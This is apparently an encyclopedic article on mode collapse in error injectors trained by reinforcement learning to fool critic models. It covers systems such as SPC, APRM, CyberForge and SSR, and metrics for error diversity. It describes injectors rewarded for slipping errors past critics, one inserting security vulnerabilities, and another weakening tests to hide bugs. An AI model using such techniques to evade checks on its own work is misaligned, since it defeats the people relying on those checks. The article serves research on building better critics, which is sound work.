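# Mode Collapse in Error Injectors Trained Against Critics

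## How an error injector and a critic are trained against each other

An error injector is a language model that takes a correct program, or a valid step in a mathematical solution, and writes a version with a mistake in it. A critic is a model that judges whether a program or step is wrong, sometimes with a written explanation. Researchers train the two against each other to keep the critic supplied with new mistakes. The injector earns reward when the critic misses a mistake, and the critic earns reward when it catches one.

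This arrangement can lead to mode collapse, in which a generator concentrates on a few kinds of output even though many others would also be acceptable. The term comes from research on generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn by competing with a classifier. For example, if off-by-one loop bounds reliably got past the critic and the reward didn't encourage other errors, most of the injected errors would eventually be off-by-one loop bounds. The critic would then become very good at checking loop bounds but get little practice with other mistakes.

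### Why critics train on inserted errors

A critic needs examples with the mistakes marked, and marking them by hand is slow. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding the faulty steps in a strong model's work takes expertise, and that labels for one model's mistakes may not suit the next model's. Inserting errors deliberately avoids most of these problems. The changed line is already known, so labeling it takes almost no work, and the correct version is available for comparison.

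OpenAI first used human contractors to insert errors, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes. The contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Raters agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse in OpenAI's automated tests, on both natural and inserted bugs.

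The collection was already adversarial because OpenAI asked contractors, who had access to a critic, to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

According to the appendix, the version of CriticGPT that came straight out of reinforcement learning had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This happened even though people had chosen those bugs and no reward had narrowed their choice. A collapsed injector would leave far larger gaps in the critic's training data.

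McAleese and colleagues also found that the inserted bugs differed a good deal from the mistakes that language models make unprompted. They named training models to do the inserting as a natural next step, in the hope that such errors would lie closer to the real ones. (BugLab, a 2021 system for finding small bugs in code, had already trained a bug-choosing model alongside a detector.)

### Policy gradients and GRPO

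An injector cannot learn its task by imitation alone, because nobody knows in advance which edits a given critic will miss. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it only needs a score for each edit after the injector makes it. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Policy-gradient training samples outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that outputs that score better than expected become more probable and the others less probable. An output's advantage is its score minus the expected score.

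Methods differ in where the expected score comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual choice for language models, estimates it with a second network that is typically as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It draws several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), output *i* in a group of *G* outputs has the advantage

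$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an injector writes eight edits of the same function. Two get past the critic and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful edit has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the two successes more probable and the six failures less so. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the reward provides no learning signal. The calculation uses only the scores, not the kind of mistake in each edit.

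GRPO also caps how much a single update gains from changing an output's probability, and it usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, in most cases the policy's starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because an advantage is meaningful only relative to the rest of its group, people often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

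### One round of training

Chen and colleagues built Self-Play Critic (SPC) to check mathematical reasoning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) presents a similar system, APRM. A process reward model is a critic that scores a solution step by step. SPC uses a close relative of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of all its samples, while APRM uses PPO.

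Each round begins with correct solutions. For SPC, three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters solve math problems, and the system picks one random step from each correct solution. About 90% of the training data comes from medium-difficulty problems, which the solving model gets right once or twice in four tries. APRM starts from the written solutions in MATH, a standard dataset of competition problems.

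To edit the step, SPC's injector first picks an error type from a fixed list of five: a logical error, a calculation error, a misunderstanding of the problem's conditions, an incorrect rule or formula, or an incorrect approach. It then writes out how to convert the correct step into a wrong one of that type. The injector learns this routine by imitation before the game starts. Chen and colleagues took pairs of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 solution steps with human labels, had GPT-4 write out how to turn each correct step into its incorrect counterpart, and trained the injector on 13,000 such examples. Juneja and colleagues don't describe a list of error types for APRM.

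The edit must then pass a validity check, which tests whether the inserted error really is an error. In SPC, the solving model finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the edited one. The edit counts as valid only if the success rate is at least 75% from the original step and 0% from the edited one.

APRM uses a test that takes less compute, an algorithmic oracle without a large language model. It compares the edited step with the reference solution on wording, matching nouns and numbers, and the order of logical operations. According to the appendix, an edited step must have between half and twice the length of the original, a cosine similarity to it between 0.5 and 0.9 (a measure of closeness in meaning, where 1 is the maximum), and a limited number of changed characters. Further tests check for mathematical faults: expressions that no longer agree,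 division by zero, theorems whose preconditions fail, and units that do not match.

Each check determines which flaws the critic can encounter. Juneja and colleagues give the example of a solution that evaluates (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by cancelling x − 1 from top and bottom, which amounts to dividing by zero, and gets 5, which is also the answer given in the problem's source. An edit that introduced this kind of flaw would fail SPC's check, because the solving model would still reach the expected answer. The same edit can pass APRM's oracle. However, the oracle's limits on length and wording exclude an edit that replaces the whole approach, which is one of the five types SPC lists.

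Removing the check altogether can lead the injector to stop producing errors. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an injector and a critic on a different task, in which the injector answers a question with claims that a source document does not support. When they removed the test for unsupported claims, the injector wrote faithful answers, the critic had nothing to find, and the average reward rose to its maximum of 1.0. They read ten of these outputs and found hallucinations in none of them, compared with nine in ten when all the checks were in place. This is a separate failure from producing too few kinds of errors.

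Valid errors go on to the critic. SPC's critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the latest step, writes a short analysis, and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. APRM's critic returns only the verdict. The two systems then reward the injector as follows.

| Outcome of the edit | Injector's reward in SPC | Injector's reward in APRM |
|---|---|---|
| The step fails the validity check | −1 | −1 |
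| The error is valid and the critic catches it | −1 | 0 |
| The error is valid and the critic misses it | +1 | +1 |

In both systems, the critic gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. APRM gives the injector a middle reward for a real error that the critic catches, which is more than it gets for leaving the step correct. SPC gives the injector the same reward for both failures, although its training data keeps them separate.

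In the last step, SPC trains both models on a batch of games it has already collected. The injector's batch holds 6,000 edits in a 1:1:1 mix: 2,000 that failed the validity check, 2,000 valid errors that the critic caught, and 2,000 that it missed. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the injector close to its starting point, and a small imitation term further stabilizes training. The critic trains on equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts.

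That mix gives successful edits far more weight than their frequency would. Before any reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues tested the injector's edits on a 7-billion-parameter solver and found that 21.5% were valid. The fooling rate, the share of valid inserted errors that the critic misses, was 20.6%. About 4% of all edits were therefore both valid and undetected, but such edits make up a third of the training batch. If they came from a few kinds of flaw, the batch would amplify those kinds. Training on failed edits also helps. Without the invalid ones, the share of valid edits dropped to 12.1%, and the fooling rate was only 19.6%.

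APRM updates the models continuously, with one taking five gradient steps while the other stays frozen, and then they swap. Its optimizer, optimistic gradient descent-ascent, uses both the previous and current gradients to reduce the cycling that can occur when two models keep adapting to each other. Half of the critic's examples are correct steps from the reference solutions. The other half are errors from the current injector and past versions of it, so that the critic can still detect errors that have become rare. Both models' objectives also include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over more outputs. Juneja and colleagues argue that these two terms prevent mode collapse.

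Some systems replace the critic with a fixer, a model that must repair the injected error instead of only finding it. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), one model does both jobs. It corrupts a stretch of its own correct reasoning, then has to continue from the corrupted text to the right final answer. A program can check that answer against the known one, so the method doesn't need a verdict on the error itself.

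### What the critics gained

Chen and colleagues tested SPC's critic on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labeled solution steps from 12 language models. Their version has 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps, so guessing would score 50%. The critic scored 70.8% after imitation training, 76.8% after one round of the game and 77.7% after two.

The second round went well only because Chen and colleagues changed the pairing. They first had the updated injector play the updated critic. Those games were lopsided, with the injector winning just 13.2% of the time, and the critic trained on them fell to 72.0%. They then paired the updated injector with the original critic, where it won 32.5% of the time, and training on those games produced the 77.7%. They suggest overfitting as a possible cause of the fall, and compare the critic to a chess player who needs opponents of similar strength. Too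 little variety in the errors could also explain the fall, and their reported results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Results on other benchmarks are more mixed than the ProcessBench averages. On DeltaBench, which draws its steps from the long reasoning of models such as DeepSeek's R1, the critic's average rose from 54.9% to 60.5% over two rounds of training against an injector. All of that gain came from correct steps, where its accuracy rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. The share of wrong steps it caught, which are errors that reasoning models really made, fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The critic may only have become less likely to label a step wrong, which would raise its accuracy on correct steps and lower it on wrong ones. On the PRM800K test set, whose steps are more like its training material, accuracy rose on both kinds of step.

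Juneja and colleagues measured APRM mostly by its effect on a solver. The solver proposes steps, the critic judges them, and the solver may try each step up to five times. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest rival process reward model across five mathematics benchmarks and four solvers, but the individual scores in their results table give a gain of about 2.3 points. Part of the mismatch arises because the table lists the rival's average with the solver Gemma-3-27B as 72.6%, although its five scores average 79.9%. APRM still scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in one.

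The critic's step scores were also useful as reward. Juneja and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with GRPO, once with reward only for correct final answers and once with the critic's step scores added. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 80.0% without the step scores and 86.8% with them. In another experiment, they varied the sizes of the injector and the critic and found that a larger injector helped more than a larger critic. They suspect that a larger injector produces a broader range of errors for the critic, but they did not measure the range.

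Continuing to train the injector seems to help the critic. Yang and colleagues compared their trained injector with a frozen one, using the same amount of critic training for each. After one round, the two critics averaged 83.8 and 83.3 across 11 test sets. After the second, the critic trained with the adapting injector reached 84.4, while the one trained with the frozen injector fell to 73.6. The comparison covers only one 4-billion-parameter model. It also cannot isolate the value of variety, because the frozen injector's errors were probably easier as well as more repetitive.

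None of these results shows whether the injector kept producing varied errors. Neither the SPC paper nor the APRM paper, appendices included, counts the injected errors by type at any point in training. The omission is a little surprising for SPC, because its injector names one of five error types before every edit, so a tally would have taken very little work. A critic can also improve while its injector produces fewer kinds of error, if the remaining kinds are common in the benchmark or if practice on them makes the critic better at finding errors in general.

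The APRM appendix shows the injector's errors on one problem, about a die whose faces change after the first roll, at three points in training. After 500 steps, the injector miscounts the odd faces. After 1,000, it misreads the rule and doubles every number. After 3,000, it works out both cases correctly but averages them with equal weight, although their probabilities differ, and gets 1/4 instead of 2/9. The errors become subtler, which is also how Juneja and colleagues interpret the sequence. But one example per stage can't show whether the injector at step 3,000 could make many kinds of subtle error or only this one.

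Juneja and colleagues report that the finished critic repeatedly accepted solutions that apply a theorem without checking its conditions. For example, it accepted the use of a convergence test for alternating series on a series whose signs do not alternate from each term to the next. An injector could have earned reward for such errors, because the oracle tests for failed preconditions. They suspect that their injector struggled to produce these errors, perhaps because the underlying model was too small. A count of the injector's errors by type would have shown whether it produced any.

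## How narrowing shows and how it is measured

A count of an injector's errors by type depends on how types are defined. For training a critic, the useful unit is the flaw family, a group of errors that the same kind of check would expose. Off-by-one loop bounds form one family, even across different programs, because working through the first and last pass of a loop reveals all of them. Flipped signs form another family.

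### Shares, entropy and the effective number of families

The simplest measure is each family's share of the valid errors. Shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% make it obvious that an injector leans on one family, but a list of shares is awkward to follow over thousands of training steps. Shannon entropy condenses the list into one number. For *k* families with shares $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

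Entropy is zero when only one family is left and reaches its maximum, ln *k*, when all *k* families are equally common. The four shares above give 0.87 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The exponential of the entropy, called the effective number of families, is easier to interpret. It is the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy. Here it is about 2.4, even though the injector still produces four families.

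Entropy doesn't depend on which families the injector uses. If the 70% moved from off-by-one bounds to misspelled variable names, the effective number would still be 2.4. Entropy also barely changes when a rare family disappears. In the example, losing a family with a 0.5% share lowers entropy by only about 0.03 nats, yet the critic no longer trains on that family. CriticGPT learned to leave out rare types, so it is useful to list the families that have dropped to zero alongside the entropy.

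All of these numbers also depend on the taxonomy, and the counts in *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) show how much. The researchers used a language model to insert security vulnerabilities into open-source C and C++ projects through two pipelines. The first picks places that can be reached by a fuzzer, a program that feeds malformed input to software to make it crash. In the second, several language-model agents choose the places and the vulnerabilities more freely. An inserted vulnerability counts as valid if the project's own tests still pass and some input triggers the fault in the altered version but not in the original. The labels come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

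| | Fuzzer-guided pipeline | Agentic pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | 146 | 48 |
| Off-by-one error | 145 | 2 |
| Null pointer dereference | 115 | 19 |
| Buffer copy without a size check | 105 | 6 |
| Improper input validation | 0 | 52 |
| All other types | 132 | 264 |
| Total valid vulnerabilities | 643 | 391 |
| Effective number of CWE types | 6.5 | 27 |
| Effective number of broader groups | 2.8 | 9.1 |

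The last two rows are calculated from the counts in the appendix. The fuzzer-guided pipeline has an effective number of 6.5 with the narrow CWE types, but only 2.8 with the broader groups that Lbath and colleagues list. Even the broader groups may overstate the variety a critic would get. They place off-by-one errors with calculation errors, but a check that every index and length stays inside its buffer would probably expose most off-by-one errors along with the out-of-bounds reads. If all of these errors count as one family, that family holds 81% of the total and the effective number falls to 1.7.

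An effective number therefore means little on its own. It becomes informative when researchers fix the taxonomy before training and apply it to every checkpoint, because a change of labels then cannot cause a fall between checkpoints.

### Narrowing, drift and rotation

Narrowing is a fall in the effective number of error families. Drift occurs when the injected errors become less like those that people or models really make, and it can happen without narrowing. To measure drift, researchers need a reference set of real errors, so that they can compare the share of each family in it with the injector's.

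In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured variety and realism separately. They prompted five models, without further training, to write wrong solutions to 37 introductory Java exercises, and compared the results with about 74,000 distinct student submissions. They measured variety as the average number of edits needed to turn the syntax tree of one wrong solution into that of another. They measured realism as the same kind of distance from each wrong solution to the nearest student submission, so a lower value means more realistic code.

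The two measures often disagreed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro described the intended mistake before writing the code, it had the highest variety (72.6) but was far from the students' code (87.4). Claude Sonnet 4, with a loop of critique and revision, was less varied (46.9) but much closer to the students' code (16.4). An injector that moved from Claude's results toward Gemini's would drift away from the students' code without its variety narrowing.

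Keramati and colleagues then sorted 205 student errors and 196 errors from Claude Sonnet 4 into eight categories. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of the model's errors and 24.9% of the students'. Boundary errors, which include off-by-one mistakes, made up 21.9% of the model's and 12.2% of the students'. The effective number of categories works out at 4.0 for the model and 6.1 for the students, and about a third of the model's errors would have to change category to match the students' shares. As a collection, the model's errors were therefore narrower than the students' and somewhat unrealistic. Part of the gap probably comes from the instructions, which asked for exactly one logical error per program. A residual category that includes programs with several faults accounted for 28.3% of the students' errors and 7.1% of the model's.

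Human ratings of individual errors did not reveal this gap. The annotators judged 84% of the model's programs to be students' work and rated its errors as more plausible than the real ones (4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). A reviewer who looks at one error at a time can judge whether a student might have made it, but not whether the same mistake appears too often.

Rotation is harder to spot. An injector may concentrate on one family until the critic learns to catch it, then move to the next. Suppose it spends a quarter of training on each of four families in turn. A count over the whole run gives an effective number of four, although at any given moment the critic sees only one family. Splitting the run into *W* windows with equal numbers of errors separates the two effects:

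$$H_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} H_w + I$$

Here $H_w$ is the entropy within window *w*, and *I* is the mutual information between family and window, which is larger the more the mix changes between windows. In the example, the average entropy within a window is zero, so *I* equals the total entropy. An injector that has narrowed and stays on the same families has a low value for both.

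Rotation can be harmful or harmless, depending on how much the critic forgets. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* treats a changing opponent as an advantage because the corrupting role has to find more effective corruptions as the repairing role improves. Counting the corruptions from each family in each window would show whether these more effective corruptions belong to new families or are subtler versions of the old ones.

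### Measures that need no taxonomy

Researchers can avoid choosing a taxonomy by measuring how much the errors differ from one another. An embedding model converts each edit into a list of numbers, so that similar edits get similar lists, and the average distance between all pairs measures variety. This method needs no labels and can also detect differences between errors in the same family.

The average distance between edits can rise while the number of families falls. Suppose ten equally common families all lie at a distance of 0.5 from one another, and edits within a family are identical. The average distance is 0.45. If the injector collapses onto two other equally common families that lie at a distance of 1 from each other, the average rises to 0.5.

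Distances also depend heavily on the code. With the same model and prompt, Keramati and colleagues found an average distance between wrong solutions of 8.0 for one exercise and 211.2 for another. They also warn that programs with different syntax trees can behave identically. Similarly, an embedding of the whole altered function mostly reflects what the function is about, since an error such as a flipped comparison changes only a character or two. Embedding just the changed lines reduces this problem but removes the context that makes the change an error.

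The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in 2022, extends the effective number to cases where items are partly similar. For *n* edits, it starts with an *n* × *n* matrix *K* of pairwise similarities, in which each edit has a similarity of 1 to itself. If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

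When edits have a similarity of 1 within a family and 0 across families, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the family shares. The Vendi score is then the effective number of families, which is 2.4 in the running example. Collapsing onto two distant clusters can raise the average distance, but the Vendi score is at most 2 if the edits within each cluster are identical.

The result still depends on the similarity function. Embedding models usually give two altered versions of the same function nearly identical embeddings. If edits from different families have a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0, the running example scores 1.25, and four equally common families score only 1.42. This small drop from 1.42 to 1.25 corresponds to a fall from 4 to 2.4 effective families. Researchers who use the Vendi score therefore need to compare it with the score of a collection they know is varied, such as a reference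 set of real errors.

### Variety within a single file

A count over a whole collection combines variety from the injector with variety from the code. Code that reads files lends itself to bounds errors and accounting code to sign errors, so an injector that mostly inserts one error for each kind of code could still look varied overall.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, a different team from the one that built SPC, address this with Mean Bug Type Entropy (MBTE). They generate many bugs for the same file, calculate the entropy of the bug types among the usable ones, and average over files:

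$$\mathrm{MBTE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(-\sum_{k} p_i(k)\log_2 p_i(k)\Big)$$

where $p_i(k)$ is the share of type *k* among the usable bugs for file *i*. Because the logarithm has base 2, the result is in bits, and an MBTE of 2 corresponds to four equally common types per file. This is also close to what an injector trained with GRPO needs, because GRPO compares several edits of the same function.

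Chen and colleagues trained their injector without a critic. They took 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 repositories, reversed them, and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn each fixed file back into the buggy one. In 55.9% of comparisons, software engineers judged its bugs more likely to occur in real development than a real issue from the same context. With the number of training examples fixed at 2,000, variety as measured by MBTE rose as the number of source repositories increased from 5 to 100.

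Chen and colleagues tested the effect of sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, by generating ten bugs for each of 50 files at six settings. MBTE rose from 0.53 bits at temperature 0 to 1.15 at 0.4 and 1.17 at 0.6, then fell to 0.71 at 1.0. Over the full range, the share of usable bugs dropped from 69.0% to 23.4%. They conclude that temperatures of 0.4 to 0.6 give the best balance.

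The drop at temperature 1.0 may partly reflect the small number of usable bugs. When 23.4% of attempts produce usable bugs, ten attempts yield an average of 2.3 per file, and two bugs can have at most 1 bit of entropy, however varied the injector is. MBTE would therefore fall even if the injector's choice of bug types had not narrowed.

The same problem affects their results on sampling budget. At temperature 0.6, MBTE rose from 0.58 bits with 5 attempts per file to 2.06 with 200, with most of the growth in the first 100. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that additional sampling keeps expanding the variety of bugs, but MBTE can rise with more attempts even if the injector's distribution never changes. If 47% of attempts were usable, as in their larger budgets, and every usable bug were equally likely to be any of four types, 5 attempts would give an average of about 0.78 bits and 200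 would give almost 2. Anyone who tracks MBTE during training should therefore compare equal numbers of usable bugs at each checkpoint. Otherwise, an injector that learns to produce more usable bugs will seem to become more varied.

The comparison with an untrained injector is more reliable because the two injectors produced similar numbers of usable bugs. Chen and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model to insert bugs, and after 200 attempts per file it reached 1.22 bits, or about 2.3 effective types per file, compared with about 4.2 for the trained injector.

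This experiment also shows why counting distinct outputs isn't enough. Removing duplicate patches left 88% of the trained injector's 4,749 usable bugs, but these amounted to about four effective types per file.

MBTE also has a limitation, which is that it doesn't measure how error types vary between files. An injector that produced the same four types in equal proportions for every file would score 2 bits, while one that produced a single type per file, but a different type for different files, would score 0. The equation for rotation applies with files in place of windows, so reporting MBTE along with the entropy of the whole collection distinguishes the two cases.

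### Skew from the prompt and skew from training

A skewed mix of errors does not prove that training caused the skew. Neither of the CyberForge pipelines trained its injector, and both used the same model, Gemma 4 31B, with the same sampling settings. Even so, one produced 145 off-by-one errors and the other only 2.

Lbath and colleagues don't explain this difference directly, but the design of the pipelines suggests a cause. The fuzzer-guided pipeline searches for places where an existing safety check protects a risky operation. It then prompts the model to weaken that check with one minimal edit, and its guidance lists off-by-one changes to a bound among the permitted modifications. The model may not add branches or edit a second file. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" is one of the few edits that meet these conditions.

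The agentic pipeline gives the model different starting points. For some vulnerabilities, it retrieves a similar function with a known historical vulnerability as an example. For others, a planning agent divides the work among specialists, each responsible for one family of weaknesses. This division probably contributes to the wider spread.

Two other factors, neither of which involves any learning by the injector, may add to the gap. Each pipeline assigns a weakness type to a location before the edit, so the same off-by-one change might count as an out-of-bounds read in the agentic pipeline. The published counts also cover only the 1,034 of 16,172 attempts that passed validation, and some types may have failed more often than others.

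*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of collapse in a system that did train its injector. In this system, Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), one 32-billion-parameter code model serves as both the injector and the fixer. It receives a software repository in a container, without bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

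As the injector, the model works out how to run the tests, then writes one patch that breaks the code and another that removes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug. The validity check runs everything and requires that a minimum number of previously passing tests now fail. Each altered file must also contribute to the bug, which the system checks by restoring the files one at a time. As the fixer, the model receives the missing tests as a description of the required behavior and has to repair the code. Its failed repairs become new, layered bugs for later attempts.

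The injector's reward depends on the solve rate *s*, the share of repair attempts (usually eight) that succeed:

| Outcome | Injector's reward in SSR |
|---|---|
| The bug fails the validity check | −1 |
| Every attempt succeeds, or none does | −0.8 |
| Some attempts succeed | 1 − 1.8*s* |

A bug that the fixer repairs once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.775, and one that it repairs seven times earns −0.575.

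After 150 training steps, SSR had gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it stayed ahead of a baseline that used the same containers but learned from issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. A fixer trained only on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs did worse than one trained alongside the injector as it generated new bugs.

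Wei and colleagues compared three prompts for the injector. The direct prompt just asks for bugs. The removal prompt asks the model to delete substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable. The third is a random choice between the removal prompt and one that tells the model to use the repository's history to undo past changes, such as old bug fixes.

With the direct prompt, the bugs collapsed into superficial one-line edits, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The fixer's resolve rate, averaged over 1,231 tasks from the two benchmarks, was lowest with the direct prompt, higher with removal alone, and highest with removal plus history. Wei and colleagues call the differences subtle and put the usual noise on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 percentage points, so the order is more informative than the size of the gaps.

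Most of the collapse probably came from the prompt rather than from reinforcement learning, since the model and the reward were the same in all three versions. The reward also discourages trivial bugs, because a bug that the fixer always repairs gets a reward of −0.8. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues dropped the solve rate and rewarded the injector only for passing the validity check. The fixer improved almost as much, which suggests that the adversarial part of the reward had little effect on how useful the bugs were. They suspect that a single noisy number contains too little information about what makes a bug hard.

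This evidence doesn't rule out a contribution from training. A reward for validity alone could favor small edits, because a one-line change is less likely to break the whole build and fail the check. Wei and colleagues also argue, on theoretical grounds, that an injector can keep making one narrow kind of problem harder without ever covering others. To isolate training's effect, they would need to sort by family a few hundred bugs generated with the direct prompt before training and a few hundred generated after it, but they report only resolve rates for the three prompts.

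The resolve rate also does not measure the effect of variety alone. Deleting whole functions produces bugs that are larger and harder as well as different, and undoing old fixes produces more realistic bugs. Any of these changes could have helped the fixer.

SSR does report repetition in another part of the system. When the model wrote issue descriptions in ordinary language, the descriptions tended to copy the test patches and fell into identical patterns. The paper attributes this to the base model's limited language skills and a reward that failed to encourage quality or variety.

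A small student project at Stanford provides minor evidence from a trained injector. The students used reinforcement learning to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model to alter short Python programs so that they failed their tests but looked correct to a second model. Of the 428 labels the students assigned by hand, 154 were for commented-out lines and 103 for renamed variables, together 60% of the total. However, the reward was also higher for programs that stayed close to the original text, which favors such edits. The students compared these counts with a set of mutation rules, not with the model's output before reinforcement learning.

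### What a critic learns from a narrow stream

A critic that trains on a narrow stream of errors may miss the error families that are rare in that stream. It may also flag correct code, because it learns that certain code, such as a loop with an explicit bound, usually contains an error.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes detectors that scored above 90% on inserted bugs but had a precision below 10% on real repositories. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the distributions of inserted and real bugs. Its remedy, training a detector first on inserted bugs and then on real ones, worked well for the three types of bug in the study.

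Precision can be this low without any narrowing, because real bugs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of correct code. Its warnings are right 90% of the time when half of the test examples contain a bug, but only about 8% of the time when one location in a hundred does. Low precision on real code is therefore weak evidence of narrowing, and a more specific test is needed.

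One option is to train a critic on every error family but one, then measure its recall on the withheld family, meaning the share of those errors it catches. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) formalizes a similar problem for mistakes by conversational systems. It divides error types into a known set, for which the detector has definitions, and an unknown set. The detector has to recognize errors from both sets and write definitions for the unknown types.

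Low recall on a withheld family means little unless it is compared with the recall of a critic that did train on that family. *HAD* (2025) is a system that detects and classifies hallucinations. On test data of the same kind as its training data, its 14-billion-parameter version had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of only 35.9 for errors of factual recall and 26.9 for errors of factual inference. It often labeled such errors as "no hallucination", mainly because it lacked the background knowledge. If someone had withheld these types from training, the withholding would have looked like the cause of the low scores.

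A critic's accuracy can also vary by type of error. *ProJudge* (2025) tested how well two multimodal models judge solution steps across five types of error. Both were fairly good at catching calculation errors and poor at catching mistakes in interpreting images. An average over all types would hide a failure on one of them, so the test should report recall separately for each type.

A full version of the test compares the model before any critic training with a critic trained without the family and a critic trained on the same number of examples with the family included. Suppose the family is flipped signs, and the three catch 35%, 40% and 75% of them. Then training on other families helped very little, and leaving out flipped signs lowered the catch rate by 35 percentage points. If the figures were 35%, 20% and 75%, training on the other families would have made the critic worse at this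 one. If they were 30%, 31% and 33%, the likely explanation would be that the family is hard for this model.

Researchers also have to compare recall at equal false-alarm rates, since a critic can catch every error by calling every step wrong. If the critics give scores, researchers can set each critic's threshold so that, for example, 5% of correct steps are flagged as wrong. If a critic gives only a verdict, they have to report both recall and the false-alarm rate, since either alone can mislead, as with SPC's results on DeltaBench.

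The choice of taxonomy affects this test too. If researchers withhold off-by-one errors but leave out-of-bounds reads in the training data, the critic still practises checking bounds, and its recall on the withheld family will be misleadingly high. Researchers should also check any residual category for errors related to the withheld family.

To estimate the damage from a partial collapse, researchers could vary each family's share of the errors instead of removing a family completely. One critic would train on four families in shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and another on the same total number of errors in equal shares. Comparing the two critics' recall would show how much the narrowing lowers it on the two rare families and how much the extra examples raise it on the common one.

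Even good coverage of the families may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In 80% of the training solutions, every step was correct. The rest contained one to four errors inserted at random positions, each followed by a statement that the model had made a mistake and then the correct step. The models learned to produce the statement and the correction, but not the error.

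This experiment trained self-correction instead of a separate critic. But Wu and colleagues measured how well the model noticed errors, which is also a critic's task, separately from how well it corrected them. They cut solutions off right after the first error and checked whether the model recognized it. The errors came either from the injector or from a twin model trained only on correct solutions, whose mistakes were therefore natural.

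The inserted errors for multiplication covered the natural ones unusually well. Wu and colleagues studied the mistakes models make in multiplication and designed six types of error to match, including wrong carries and altered digits. For each model, they took 100 solutions with natural errors and drew 10,000 inserted errors at the point where each natural error occurred. The inserted errors included exact copies of between 95% and 99% of the natural ones.

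The models still recognized fewer natural errors than inserted ones. On multiplication, the model based on Qwen2.5 recognized 100% of the inserted errors and 78% of the natural ones, and the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. For the model based on Gemma 3, recognition fell from 83% to 20%. The largest reported drop was on Sudoku, from 94% to 8% for Qwen2.5, but coverage was measured only for multiplication, so gaps in the Sudoku errors could explain part of the drop. Final accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

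The Sudoku task also gives a small example of the effect of narrow training. Wu and colleagues inserted an equal mix of invalid moves and moves that the puzzle did not yet force. When they inserted only invalid moves, the models did not learn to correct errors at all.

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way their inserted errors did not. The injector placed its errors at random, whereas a model makes mistakes at steps that are difficult for it. A model may also be especially poor at noticing its own kind of mistake. When the Qwen2.5 model failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original wrong step in 25% of cases. A separate critic with different weaknesses might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

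Inserted errors alone are therefore not enough for the withheld-family test. In this experiment, the Qwen2.5 model recognized every inserted multiplication error but missed more than a fifth of the natural ones. Each family in the test also needs natural errors, preferably from the models whose work the critic will have to check.

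## Why reward concentrates the injector on a few flaws

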